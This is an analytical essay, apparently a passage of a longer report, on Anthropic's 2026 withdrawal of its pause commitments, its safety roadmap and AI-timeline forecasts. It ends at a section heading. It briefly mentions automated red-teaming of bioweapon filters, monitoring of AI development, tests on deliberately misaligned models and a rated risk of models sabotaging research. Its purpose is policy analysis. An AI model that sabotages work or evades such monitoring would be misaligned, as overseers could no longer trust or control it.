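In the same rewrite that removed its entry-level research threshold, Anthropic withdrew a much larger commitment. Its policy had implied that it would stop developing more powerful models if it could not protect them from government-backed attackers. Since 24 February 2026, Anthropic has only recommended that the industry as a whole provide that level of protection. A lab has little reason to accept bad publicity for withdrawing a commitment it never expects to act on, so Anthropic probably thought it might have to act on this one.

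### What the higher levels required

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite, had two thresholds that called for more than ASL-3 protections. The first covered AI that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second, AI R&D-5, covered AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress. Anthropic never fully defined the safeguards for either.

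The best account of how insiders understood the higher-level commitments is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a personal post published the same day as the new policy. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of safety policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He wrote that people generally understood the higher levels to require protecting model weights from state-backed programmes. The levels might also have required models that such programmes could not jailbreak. If Anthropic reached a threshold without these safeguards, it would have to pause.

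Anthropic's commitments had an escape clause, which GovAI traces to the 2023 policy. That policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. The clause did not cover the case where Anthropic reached a threshold well ahead of everyone else.

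| Threshold | What people understood version 2.2 to require | What Anthropic plans to do under version 3.0 | What it recommends for every lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping expert-backed teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Protection against state-backed attackers, or a pause | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use | A strong argument that such teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
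| Doubling the pace of AI progress | Protection against state-backed attackers, or a pause | Research into stronger security, close monitoring of its own AI development, and Risk Reports that outsiders review | The same argument, extended to teams backed by the most powerful states and to malicious insiders |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says that meeting either recommendation would probably require security at about level 4 on RAND's five-level scale. The insiders in the last row include the company's chief executive. Less than a year earlier, Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to cover.

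GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections. For future protections, Anthropic's old policy started from a high standard that the company could lower if rivals did not match it. The new policy starts from a lower standard, which Anthropic promises to raise only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

### Two years to the thresholds

Karnofsky disclosed that Anthropic's leaders saw "a reasonable probability" that, by early 2028, models would have abilities likely to put them over the two thresholds. He knew of no plausible way to build the safeguards by then except by pausing development, "potentially for years", or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

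He also thought pausing alone would be a mistake. He expected some companies not far behind Anthropic to see its pause as an opportunity, and governments to dismiss it as alarmism because Anthropic could not yet prove that its models were dangerous.

This is one of the most direct statements about timelines that anyone at a lab has made to explain a safety policy, but "reasonable" and "likely" are imprecise. The probability of crossing the thresholds by February 2028 is 21% if they mean 30% and 70%, and 54% if they mean 60% and 90%.

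Readers could not have inferred the two-year figure from the withdrawal alone. The withdrawal shows only that Anthropic thought a model might reach the thresholds before the safeguards were ready, which depends on how long the safeguards take to build as well as on how fast AI progresses. A lab that expected the safeguards to take ten years would have the same problem if it expected a model to reach the threshold in eight.

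Anthropic had probably raised its estimate of how long the security work would take. RAND's report on protecting model weights describes its highest level, security against the most capable governments, as "currently not possible", and adds that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic cited that assessment when it announced the new policy. Karnofsky wrote that he now had a better sense of how hard it is to keep weights from the strongest attackers. Anthropic may therefore have shortened its forecast of AI progress by less than it appears.

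### The price of keeping a promise

The formula for the minimum probability implied by spending on a safeguard, (*c* − *b*)/*L*, also applies to withdrawing a promise. *c* is the damage to the lab's reputation from withdrawing the promise now, *L* is the loss if the promise's conditions are met, and *b* is what the lab gains from withdrawing even if they never are. *L* could be the loss from a long pause or the loss from breaking the promise when its conditions are met.

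Suppose that withdrawing a promise early costs a lab $300 million in lost trust, while breaking it when it comes due would cost $1 billion. If withdrawing has no other benefit, the lab should do it only if it thinks the promise has more than a 30% chance of coming due. If being free of the promise is worth $200 million whether or not it comes due, that threshold falls to 10%. If being free of it is worth $300 million or more, the lab should withdraw however small the chance, so the withdrawal is no evidence of what the lab expects.

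Karnofsky argued that a change at the last possible moment would send other labs a much worse signal than a considered revision, and that this moment "could be relatively soon".

The value of *c* is harder to judge. Anthropic received hostile headlines and lost the trust of some people who follow AI safety closely, but no regulator or court punished it for the change. If its leaders foresaw this, *c* was small and so was the minimum probability. When a lab can easily abandon a promise, both the promise and its withdrawal are less informative.

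### Anthropic's other reasons

Anthropic and Karnofsky gave four other reasons for the change. Each is an alternative explanation to short timelines only if a lab that thought the thresholds were, say, fifteen years away would have made the same change for that reason.

Competition is the reason Anthropic stressed most. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and the escape clause covered the case where a less careful rival reached the thresholds first. A lab with fifteen years before it reached them could also wait to see who its rivals were. Competition therefore explains the withdrawal only if the thresholds are close. The withdrawal may even suggest that Anthropic thought it could reach them first, because the escape clause would not have released it from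 its commitments in that case.

Karnofsky had a separate reason for not relying on the clause. He expected that invoking it would alarm nobody and would lead other labs to think they could scrap their commitments when they became inconvenient. He also thought staff could not work to two incompatible plans at once.

The second reason was that governments had been slow to act. Anthropic had hoped that by the time models reached the higher levels, the dangers would be obvious and governments would help with safeguards that no company could build alone. It now called government engagement "a long-term project". That is a problem only if Anthropic expects to need the help soon, since over fifteen years several presidential elections could change the US government's position. Karnofsky also said that the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by February 2026, so they don't explain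 the timing of the change.

Ambiguous thresholds would be a problem for any lab, whatever its timelines, and Anthropic had spent nine months unable to show whether its models could help a novice build a biological weapon. But if Anthropic had only wanted clearer thresholds, it could have rewritten them and kept the safeguards. The old rules required the safeguards as soon as Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, so ambiguity also brought the deadline forward. The withdrawal is therefore better evidence of when Anthropic expected to be unable to rule out a crossing than of when it expected models to cross the thresholds.

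The best alternative explanation for the withdrawal is Karnofsky's complaint that the commitments distorted Anthropic's priorities. In his view, the push for ASL-3 security led the company to concentrate on the theft of weights and perhaps to neglect duller improvements that would have protected it against many kinds of attack. A lab with long timelines would want to fix that too. For the higher levels, however, he says staff could either attempt "Hail Marys", ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. They would not have faced that choice if the thresholds had been fifteen years away. Much of *b*, the benefit of dropping the promise, therefore came from expecting to reach the thresholds much sooner, which is the expectation that the withdrawal is supposed to reveal.

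Two of the four reasons, competition and slow governments, depend on short timelines. Without short timelines, the other two could have led to some revision, but probably not to the removal of the pause.

### A year of drafts

Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, said staff were discussing something like it in January 2025. Many employees had seen near-final drafts at least three months before the release.

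These dates weaken some of the official reasons for the rewrite. In February 2025, Anthropic had not yet activated ASL-3 and was confident that its best model fell below the biological threshold. Its long struggle with ambiguity came later, so it may have strengthened the case for the rewrite but could not have prompted it.

The dates also show that a published policy can lag behind opinion inside a lab. When Anthropic added the requirement of at least ASL-4 security for AI R&D-5 on 31 March 2025, the person who would lead the next rewrite had been arguing for a different approach for at least a month. An outsider who took the March text as a sign that Anthropic was confident of meeting the standard would have missed that disagreement.

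Karnofsky denied that the rewrite was a response to high risk from the models of the time, and said he did not think the risk was high. This is compatible with the two-year forecast, because a lab can think its present models are safe and still expect dangerous ones. His denial does rule out a more alarming interpretation, that Anthropic had already built a model beyond the thresholds and was changing the rules to release it. He has an obvious interest in denying that, and one commenter on his post pointed out that he stands to become very rich through his marriage if Anthropic sells shares. But the rewrite took a year to draft, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden reaction to a single model.

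### Pressure to find models below the line

Karnofsky also said everyone knew that declaring a model to be over one of the higher thresholds could be "extremely damaging to the company", because the old policy would then require a pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

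The commenter aysja replied that if a company feels pressure to misjudge risk because the truth would be damaging, people should doubt whether it can govern itself. Karnofsky answered in the comments on his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had meant psychological pressure, like the reluctance anyone feels to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives. His clarification makes the account less scandalous but does not make the findings more reliable. Unconscious bias may be harder to correct than an order from a manager, since nobody can refuse or report it.

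To see how an outsider should adjust, suppose 20% of the models a lab assesses are over a threshold. A lab under no pressure would miss 10% of these and wrongly flag 5% of the models below the threshold. A lab under pressure would miss 40% but wrongly flag only 1%.

| What the lab announces | Chance the model is over the threshold, without pressure | Chance with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 3% | 9% |
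| Over the threshold | 82% | 94% |

Pressure makes a lab's reassurances less reliable and its warnings more reliable, and readers should adjust for this most where a warning would hurt the lab most. Karnofsky was describing the higher thresholds. His account is a weaker reason to doubt Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its entry-level research threshold, because Anthropic already had the security that threshold required.

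He expected Anthropic to be more candid under version 3.0, because a Risk Report has no automatic consequences. The company promises to say when its models pose significant risk, even if they add little to the risk from other labs' models. If it relies heavily on the comparison with other labs to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report. Outsiders can watch for such an approval, which would mean that Anthropic considered the industry's overall risk high.

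The drawback is that an admission is less credible when it has no consequences. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have been very hard to dismiss, because Anthropic would have had to stop work. Under the new one, Anthropic could make that finding more easily, but readers would have somewhat more reason to doubt it. Aysja's objection also still applies in part, because a frank Risk Report could frighten customers or invite regulation.

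### Whether it had been a promise at all

Economists use the image of Odysseus tied to the mast to describe binding commitments, and Anthropic's staff used it to describe the company's policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. Mowshowitz quotes an earlier exchange in which a critic doubted that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, dismissed the critic and called the conditions "very clear".

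After the rewrite, Hubinger said that he had been describing where the lines were, not claiming that Anthropic would never move them. Karnofsky said that METR's original proposal for such policies had included an escape clause, and that he had always hoped they would lead to regulation, not to a voluntary pause. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but said he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. Thomas conceded that Anthropic's staff, himself included, had shown poor judgement in making the commitments sound far more rigid than they were.

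Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on for important decisions, though he thanked it for saying so in advance. TIME also treated the change as the abandonment of a pledge. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, TIME reported that Amodei and the board had approved the change unanimously. Kaplan denied that it was a "U-turn", but his denial is unconvincing because Anthropic dropped the pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. However, TIME overstated the old rule when it wrote that the policy had "categorically barred" such training, because the escape clause allowed exceptions.

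For forecasting, whether the promise ever constrained Anthropic matters more than whether Anthropic behaved badly. The promise constrained it only weakly, because Anthropic could withdraw it whenever it became hard to keep. Outsiders should therefore treat a lab's promise to pause mainly as Delphic guidance, a forecast of the lab's own behaviour based on its current intentions.

Before the change, Habryka repeatedly told people that no AI company could make itself secure against governments without crippling its business, and that Anthropic would probably change the requirement before the deadline. Employees dismissed this at the time. He was right because he considered what Anthropic would do when complying would hurt its business, instead of relying on its written policy.

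Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund gave a mixed verdict in their analysis for GovAI. They first reacted badly to the loss of the pause commitment but became more positive after studying the new policy. They reasoned that Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and then use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer something else. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Mowshowitz agrees that honesty was better than pretence, but argues that a company should still face the consequences of having made a promise, even if it was right to break it.

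Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without adopting Anthropic's new forms of disclosure. They thought Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on what competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They also argued that if the basic problem was that a company would lose out to competitors by stopping alone, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation. Anthropic has since partly answered this last criticism. Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, these include a speed limit meant to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

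Chris Painter of METR told TIME that Anthropic believed it had to "shift into triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He welcomed the Risk Reports but feared that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Karnofsky answers that the thresholds never worked as intended, because there was no single point at which a model became dangerous enough to persuade the rest of the world.

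### The promises that remain

Anthropic kept some promises that depend on its competitors. They apply mainly to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
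| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In a second post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz pointed out that the list omits the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has no clear lead over a strong competitor with weaker safeguards. In that case, none of the promises requires a delay. Karnofsky described this part of the policy as a signal of intentions, not a serious solution to the race between labs. He was reluctant to promise more because a lab can rarely know what its rivals have built or how well they protect it.

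If Anthropic ever acted on the first promise, it would reveal that it believed both that it had, or would soon have, a model able to double the pace of AI progress, and that nobody else was close. Labs like to hint at a lead because it pleases investors. A lab that delayed its own model because of its lead would be far more believable, since it would be giving up part of that lead.

The length of the delay would also give a rough minimum for Anthropic's lead. The promise to delay lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it is significantly ahead. If it had a nine-month lead and regarded three months as significant, it could wait about six months while its rivals kept going. A longer delay would imply a larger lead, slower rivals or some other reason for waiting.

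If Anthropic does nothing, outsiders learn much less, because it may have no highly capable model, no lead, or no clear evidence about its competitors. But if it announced that a model was highly capable and neither delayed nor published a strong argument for safety, that would suggest it did not think it had a clear lead.

The four smaller revisions that followed left these promises in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, still has an appendix on competitors, and Anthropic listed that version as current on 2 December.

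### A pause without a promise

Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any leading AI company would significantly slow down on its own because of a policy like this. Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down by postponing its next main training run. It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

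Karnofsky's prediction may still be right as worded, because Amodei announced the pause in an essay, after Anthropic had withdrawn the promise that might once have required it. Karnofsky had also acknowledged that pausing alone could become a good idea in some circumstances. But the February withdrawal did not mean that Anthropic would slow down only if its rivals did. The pause fits better with what Karnofsky said about timing, since Anthropic was again struggling to build protections as fast as its models improved.

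The new pause is also narrower than the old promise, which covered training as well as release. A company that stops releasing models to the public can still use them internally, where they could speed up AI research. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Whether this pause meets that condition depends on how long it lasts and how much business Anthropic loses. The two-year forecast also remains open until February 2028.

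## Anthropic's dated safety roadmap and its early 2027 marker

When Anthropic withdrew its higher-level commitments in February 2026, it also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety projects with target dates. The roadmap is the closest any of the three labs has come to a central bank's published projection, because it puts a date on a capability. Anthropic calls it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Examples include energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. Anthropic expects to have met most of the roadmap's goals by then.

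Anthropic removes sensitive details from the public version of the roadmap but shows the complete text to all full-time employees, who could object if they thought the date was invented. However, the company also describes the goals as a "forcing function" to make departments work together, which gives it a reason to choose an early date to hurry them along.

### The goals and their deadlines

Anthropic set eight goals in February and has since added four. Its archive page, *Previous goals*, keeps the earlier wording of goals the company has finished or changed.

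| Goal | First deadline | Changes | State at the October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 Apr 2026 | – | Completed 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Start one to three experimental security projects | 1 Apr 2026 | – | Completed by 2 April, with two projects |
| First phase of a mock research environment under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Set in April; postponed in May to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", mostly without physical security |
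| Prototype that proves which model produced an output | 30 Sep 2026 | Set in April | Completed |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 Jul 2026 | – | Recorded as completed on 8 July |
| Uphold Claude's constitution, the document describing its intended character | 1 Oct 2026 | Wording clarified in July | Retired |
| Automated red-teaming (attacking its own safeguards) | 1 Jan 2027 | – | Completed 6 October |
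| Automated investigation of attacks by users | 1 Jan 2027 | – | Open |
| "Eyes on everything": records of all critical AI development, analysed by AI | 1 Jan 2027 | – | Open |
| Broad upgrade of the company's security | 1 Jul 2027 | Two areas added in October | Open |
| Policy proposal on evaluators working inside labs | 15 Dec 2026 | Set in October | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 Jan 2027 | Set in October | Open |

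Anthropic stated its confidence in several of these goals. It was "highly confident" of the two due in April and had met both by April 2. It had "moderate confidence" in the red-teaming goal, which it met 87 days early, and in much of the constitution goal, which it retired 18 days after the deadline. It had kept the constitution up to date but had tested its alignment methods on deliberately misaligned models less than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking its training data against the constitution because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

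That is a respectable record, but it is weak evidence of how well Anthropic forecasts AI, because Anthropic was forecasting its own work and decides for itself whether a goal is complete.

Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the outsiders it pays to break its biological weapons filters, using eight questions and three generations of filters. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months. If AI also speeds up the building of safeguards, a similar project in 2027 will need less lead time than the seven months for Anthropic's biological safeguards in 2025.

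### Which deadlines come before the marker

Seven of the eight goals from February were due by 1 January 2027, three of them on that day. The schedule looks as if it was worked backwards from early 2027, though 1 January is also a natural deadline.

The exception is the broad security upgrade, due on 1 July 2027. It is the largest project on the list and the one most directly concerned with preventing theft of model weights. Anthropic evidently knew the upgrade would come late, because the company left it out of the goals it expected to have met by the time AI could automate research.

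Anthropic allowed 497 days for the upgrade, from 19 February 2026 to July 2027. To finish by 1 January 2027 at the same speed, it would have had to start in August 2025. The July deadline is therefore better evidence of how long the work takes than of when Anthropic expects to need it. A company certain that AI would automate research in early 2027 would have been very uncomfortable with this schedule, but one that thought it merely possible could accept the gap, especially since many of the improvements will be in place before the last one is finished.

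The postponement in May is more revealing. Anthropic moved staff from the mock research environment to the security upgrade, and explained that it doubted isolated networks were feasible "inside the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed". A lab that expected powerful AI in ten years would have had no reason to reject isolated networks as too slow to build. But the decision was also convenient for Anthropic, because the project would have made its researchers less productive. By October it had partly changed its mind, and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

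The spending is only weak evidence of what Anthropic expects. Like the ASL-3 security controls, most of this work is useful whatever the models can do, so by the earlier *c*/*L* reasoning Anthropic could justify it even if it assigned a low probability to automation in early 2027.

### What "plausible, as soon as" leaves open

A central bank's projection usually gives a central estimate, with some outcomes above it and some below. Anthropic's sentence gives only the early end of a range. To see how little this reveals about the middle, let *p* be the probability that the capability arrives by time *T*. If the chance of arrival is the same every month, the median arrival time is

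*T* × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*)

If the monthly chance starts at zero and rises steadily, as it might when models keep improving, the median is

*T* × √(ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*))

Taking "early 2027" to end in April, *T* is about 14 months from the roadmap's publication.

| What "plausible" means | Median if the monthly chance is constant | Median if it rises steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by April 2027 | End of 2033 | Early 2029 |
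| 25% | End of 2028 | End of 2027 |
| 40% | Autumn 2027 | Summer 2027 |

All six dates are compatible with the roadmap, and they span more than six years.

In May 2026 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, put the probability that AI could do fully autonomous research and development by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). If the probability is exactly 60%, the same two assumptions give a median between about May and August 2028 and a chance of arrival by April 2027 of between 11% and 28%. A chance in that range is a reasonable meaning for "plausible". Clark's figure is one person's estimate, and full autonomy is a stricter condition than the roadmap's, which a dramatic acceleration would also satisfy.

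### A confirmed forecast or an unrevised page

The sentence about early 2027 is identical in Anthropic's May version and its October update. If the company had reconsidered the date and kept it, that would be valuable evidence, because by October it had eight more months of test results.

The surrounding text suggests that nobody revised the passage. It describes "today's" models under the date 22 February 2026. It still lists the constitution goal, which Anthropic retired in the same update, and refers to "provable inference", a name the update replaced. It rates the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Anthropic's models as very low, but according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had raised its estimate of that kind of risk to "low" in August.

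Suppose there is a 95% chance that Anthropic would have left the sentence unchanged if it still believed the date, and a 70% chance if it had changed its mind, since it might not have updated the page yet. Finding the sentence unchanged should then raise a reader's confidence that Anthropic still believes the date from 50% to 58%.

Anthropic wrote its new goal on the pace of AI development in October, so it is more recent evidence. The company warned that automated AI research "could accelerate progress faster than governance or safety measures can keep up", and set a mid-January deadline for proposing what governments should do. That deadline suggests Anthropic still took early 2027 seriously. But three months is also a normal amount of time to write a policy paper, and Anthropic can meet the goal by explaining why it decided not to publish one.

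### What Anthropic told the White House in 2025

The roadmap's early 2027 date goes back to Anthropic's March 2025 response to a White House request for advice on an AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) described "powerful AI" as a system with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The system could also use every interface available to a person working at a computer, work on its own for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots. Anthropic called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

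In the submission, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but in the announcement on its website it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Only the second statement is a forecast, since the first could still be true if powerful AI arrived later. Anthropic credited the date in the announcement to Amodei's October 2024 essay, but he had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

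Labs usually have reason to tell governments that danger is distant, but here Anthropic had reason to say it was close. It was asking for tighter controls on chip exports to China and for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and both requests are more urgent if powerful AI is less than two years away. This may explain why the more confident wording appeared in an announcement meant to win support for them.

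In mid-2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the trends behind recent progress continued for "only a year or two longer", which implies a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The middle of Anthropic's range had therefore moved about a year later in the roughly 15 months since the submission. Amodei still thought powerful AI was close, but the expected wait had shortened only slightly.

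### Greenblatt's critique

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt examined the prediction in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025. He put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He thought some of Anthropic's statements implied a probability above 50% and others around 25%, and he settled on 50% as a fair reading of the company's view.

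Greenblatt made the prediction testable by interpreting "powerful AI" as AI that could do essentially all AI research without human help, most scientific research that people can do remotely, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI is still obviously incapable of these things at the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed.

He then worked out what should happen before that point using *AI 2027*, an existing scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. He compressed its timeline to about 60% of its original length so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027.

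| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Those that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | – | Essentially all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Essentially all AI research |

Greenblatt expected progress to be three or four times slower than this, so December 2026 would look roughly like the table's March. His main reason was METR's trend in time horizons, which then pointed to about 16 hours by the end of 2026. He also thought that being able to do long tasks would not be enough to automate a lab's engineering, because AI would have to beat the lab's best engineers at their hardest work, and the last few missing skills might take a long time. Even making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI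 progress by only about 70%, because research also depends on computing power and other kinds of work.

He had some sympathy for one counterargument. AI agents could barely do software engineering 18 months earlier, so the trend was short, and people who had watched them improve might reasonably expect them to become fully capable of it within another 18 months.

METR's November 2026 figure of 27 hours, on a harder set of tasks, is well above the 16 hours that Greenblatt extrapolated. But the gap is less than one doubling, or about three months of progress at the current rate. Greenblatt suggested halving METR's results to compare them with real work inside a lab, which gives 13.5 hours. That is between his March milestone of one working day and his June milestone of two working weeks, but much closer to the March one. Progress was faster than he expected but still seven or eight months behind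 the schedule that powerful AI in March 2027 would have needed.

This comparison uses a schedule that Anthropic never endorsed. Greenblatt wrote it because the company had published almost no intermediate predictions. He found one from March 2025, when Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Amodei's date was therefore at least nine months too early, even at his own company.

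### What the Risk Reports say about the future

Anthropic could update the forecast in its regular Risk Reports, but these are mostly about existing models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) found Claude Opus 4.6 "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields. Anthropic expected that most or all of that research might become automatable "in the next few years". In the report's "Looking forward" section, Anthropic promises better tests but gives no dates.

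Anthropic published this in the same month as the roadmap. A model that was far from full automation had about a year to reach it, so the two documents are consistent only if Anthropic expected very fast progress or used "plausible" to describe a fairly unlikely outcome.

The evidence behind "far from" was thin. A score below 0.6 on one set of research tasks would have let Anthropic rule out that Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher, but the model scored 0.613. The company relied more on a survey of 16 technical staff, none of whom thought that, with better tools, the model would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They said it could not manage vague, week-long tasks and did not know enough about the company to set priorities. Their median estimate was that the model made them twice as productive. If that is right, Anthropic's engineers were slightly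 ahead of Greenblatt's March milestone, though people are poor judges of their own speed.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. One gap in the report is that Anthropic concluded the model had not reached a threshold by arguing that it could not fully automate research, even though the threshold also covers dramatic acceleration.

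In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from automated research from very low to low and was less confident in its judgement, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's long review of the report. AI had not doubled the pace of AI progress, but Anthropic thought it was increasing that pace. Mowshowitz also says that substantial numbers of engineers now thought the models could replace junior staff within several months.

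Anthropic had also built a test from problems its researchers had already solved, and measured how often a model could find the underlying cause. An unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The company chose that bar by judgement, and diagnosing a known problem is only one part of a researcher's job, so the seemingly small gap doesn't show that Model 2 was close to replacing them.

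Mowshowitz wanted the report to project the risks from future models too, and it contains one indirect projection. Anthropic lists four kinds of safeguard that it plans to complete by the time a model reaches the automated research threshold. One of them, "eyes on everything", is due on 1 January 2027. By setting that date, Anthropic acted as if no model would reach the threshold before then.

### Where the predictions stand in December 2026

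| What Anthropic wrote | State in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| We expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 (announcement, March 2025) | 2026 is almost over and nobody has announced it | Probably wrong |
| Powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027 (submission, March 2025) | No outcome would clearly contradict it | Too weak to score |
| AI could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate top research teams as soon as early 2027 (roadmap, February 2026) | AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but the pace had not doubled by the August report | Open, and hard to prove wrong |
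| Most roadmap goals will be met by then (February 2026) | Three of the six goals it names are complete, two are due on 1 January and one is retired | On course |

If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 75 hours by the end of April 2027. By Greenblatt's conversion, models would then complete about half of the internal engineering tasks that take a person a working week. Such models would be remarkable tools, but well short of a country of geniuses. Including unreleased models doesn't change this estimate much, since Model 2 is only about a month of progress ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own capability index.

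Greenblatt's 6% estimate still looks about right. Models improved faster than he expected, which would justify a higher figure, but only a few months remain for AI to automate the rest of engineering and then the rest of research. He had said he would raise his estimate only to about 15% even if the demanding schedule held through June 2026.

The roadmap's event is more likely to happen on time than the powerful AI Anthropic predicted in March 2025, because it requires only a dramatic acceleration. By the simple formula used earlier, the pace of Anthropic's research would double once Claude's share of that research reached half. The share was 26% in August and growing fast. Anthropic could therefore reach its marker in early 2027 even if its prediction about powerful AI proves wrong.

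## What labs disclose when the law requires it

Since 2025, European and American rules have required labs to put some of their expectations and risks in writing, and a lab that misleads its readers can face penalties. Readers can use these disclosures to check voluntary documents such as Anthropic's roadmap, where leaving a page out of date breaks no law.

### A forecast owed to Brussels

The EU's AI Act obliges makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out one way to comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, which includes a duty to forecast.

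Under the code, a lab divides each risk into tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. It must then estimate when it reasonably expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or joint estimates with other labs. The lab must also justify the estimate and explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

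None of the three labs' own policies contains a forecast this specific, but the requirement's wording leaves room for evasion. "Reasonably foresee" could mean the most likely date or the earliest date worth planning for. A lab could also answer "between three months and three years" without saying how likely the early end is.

Probability distributions would be much easier to score. If three labs each covered three risks, the EU would have nine forecasts at a time. After a few years it could check whether events that the labs gave a 20% chance happened about a fifth of the time. Joint estimates would weaken this test, because the forecasts would no longer be independent.

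The public can't run the test, because only the EU's AI Office has to be given the full framework. Labs send it an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can also leave out sensitive commercial information, which could easily include the date when a lab expects its next big advance.

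According to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter article, the code has 29 signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

The AI Office gained full enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $1 billion on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone. A lab risks little by giving an honest forecast that turns out wrong, because the code treats information about future plans as subject to change. It would risk more if its internal documents contradicted the estimate it gave the regulator. It still has some reason to choose late dates, because its only reader has the power to regulate it.

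### What the labs published in reply

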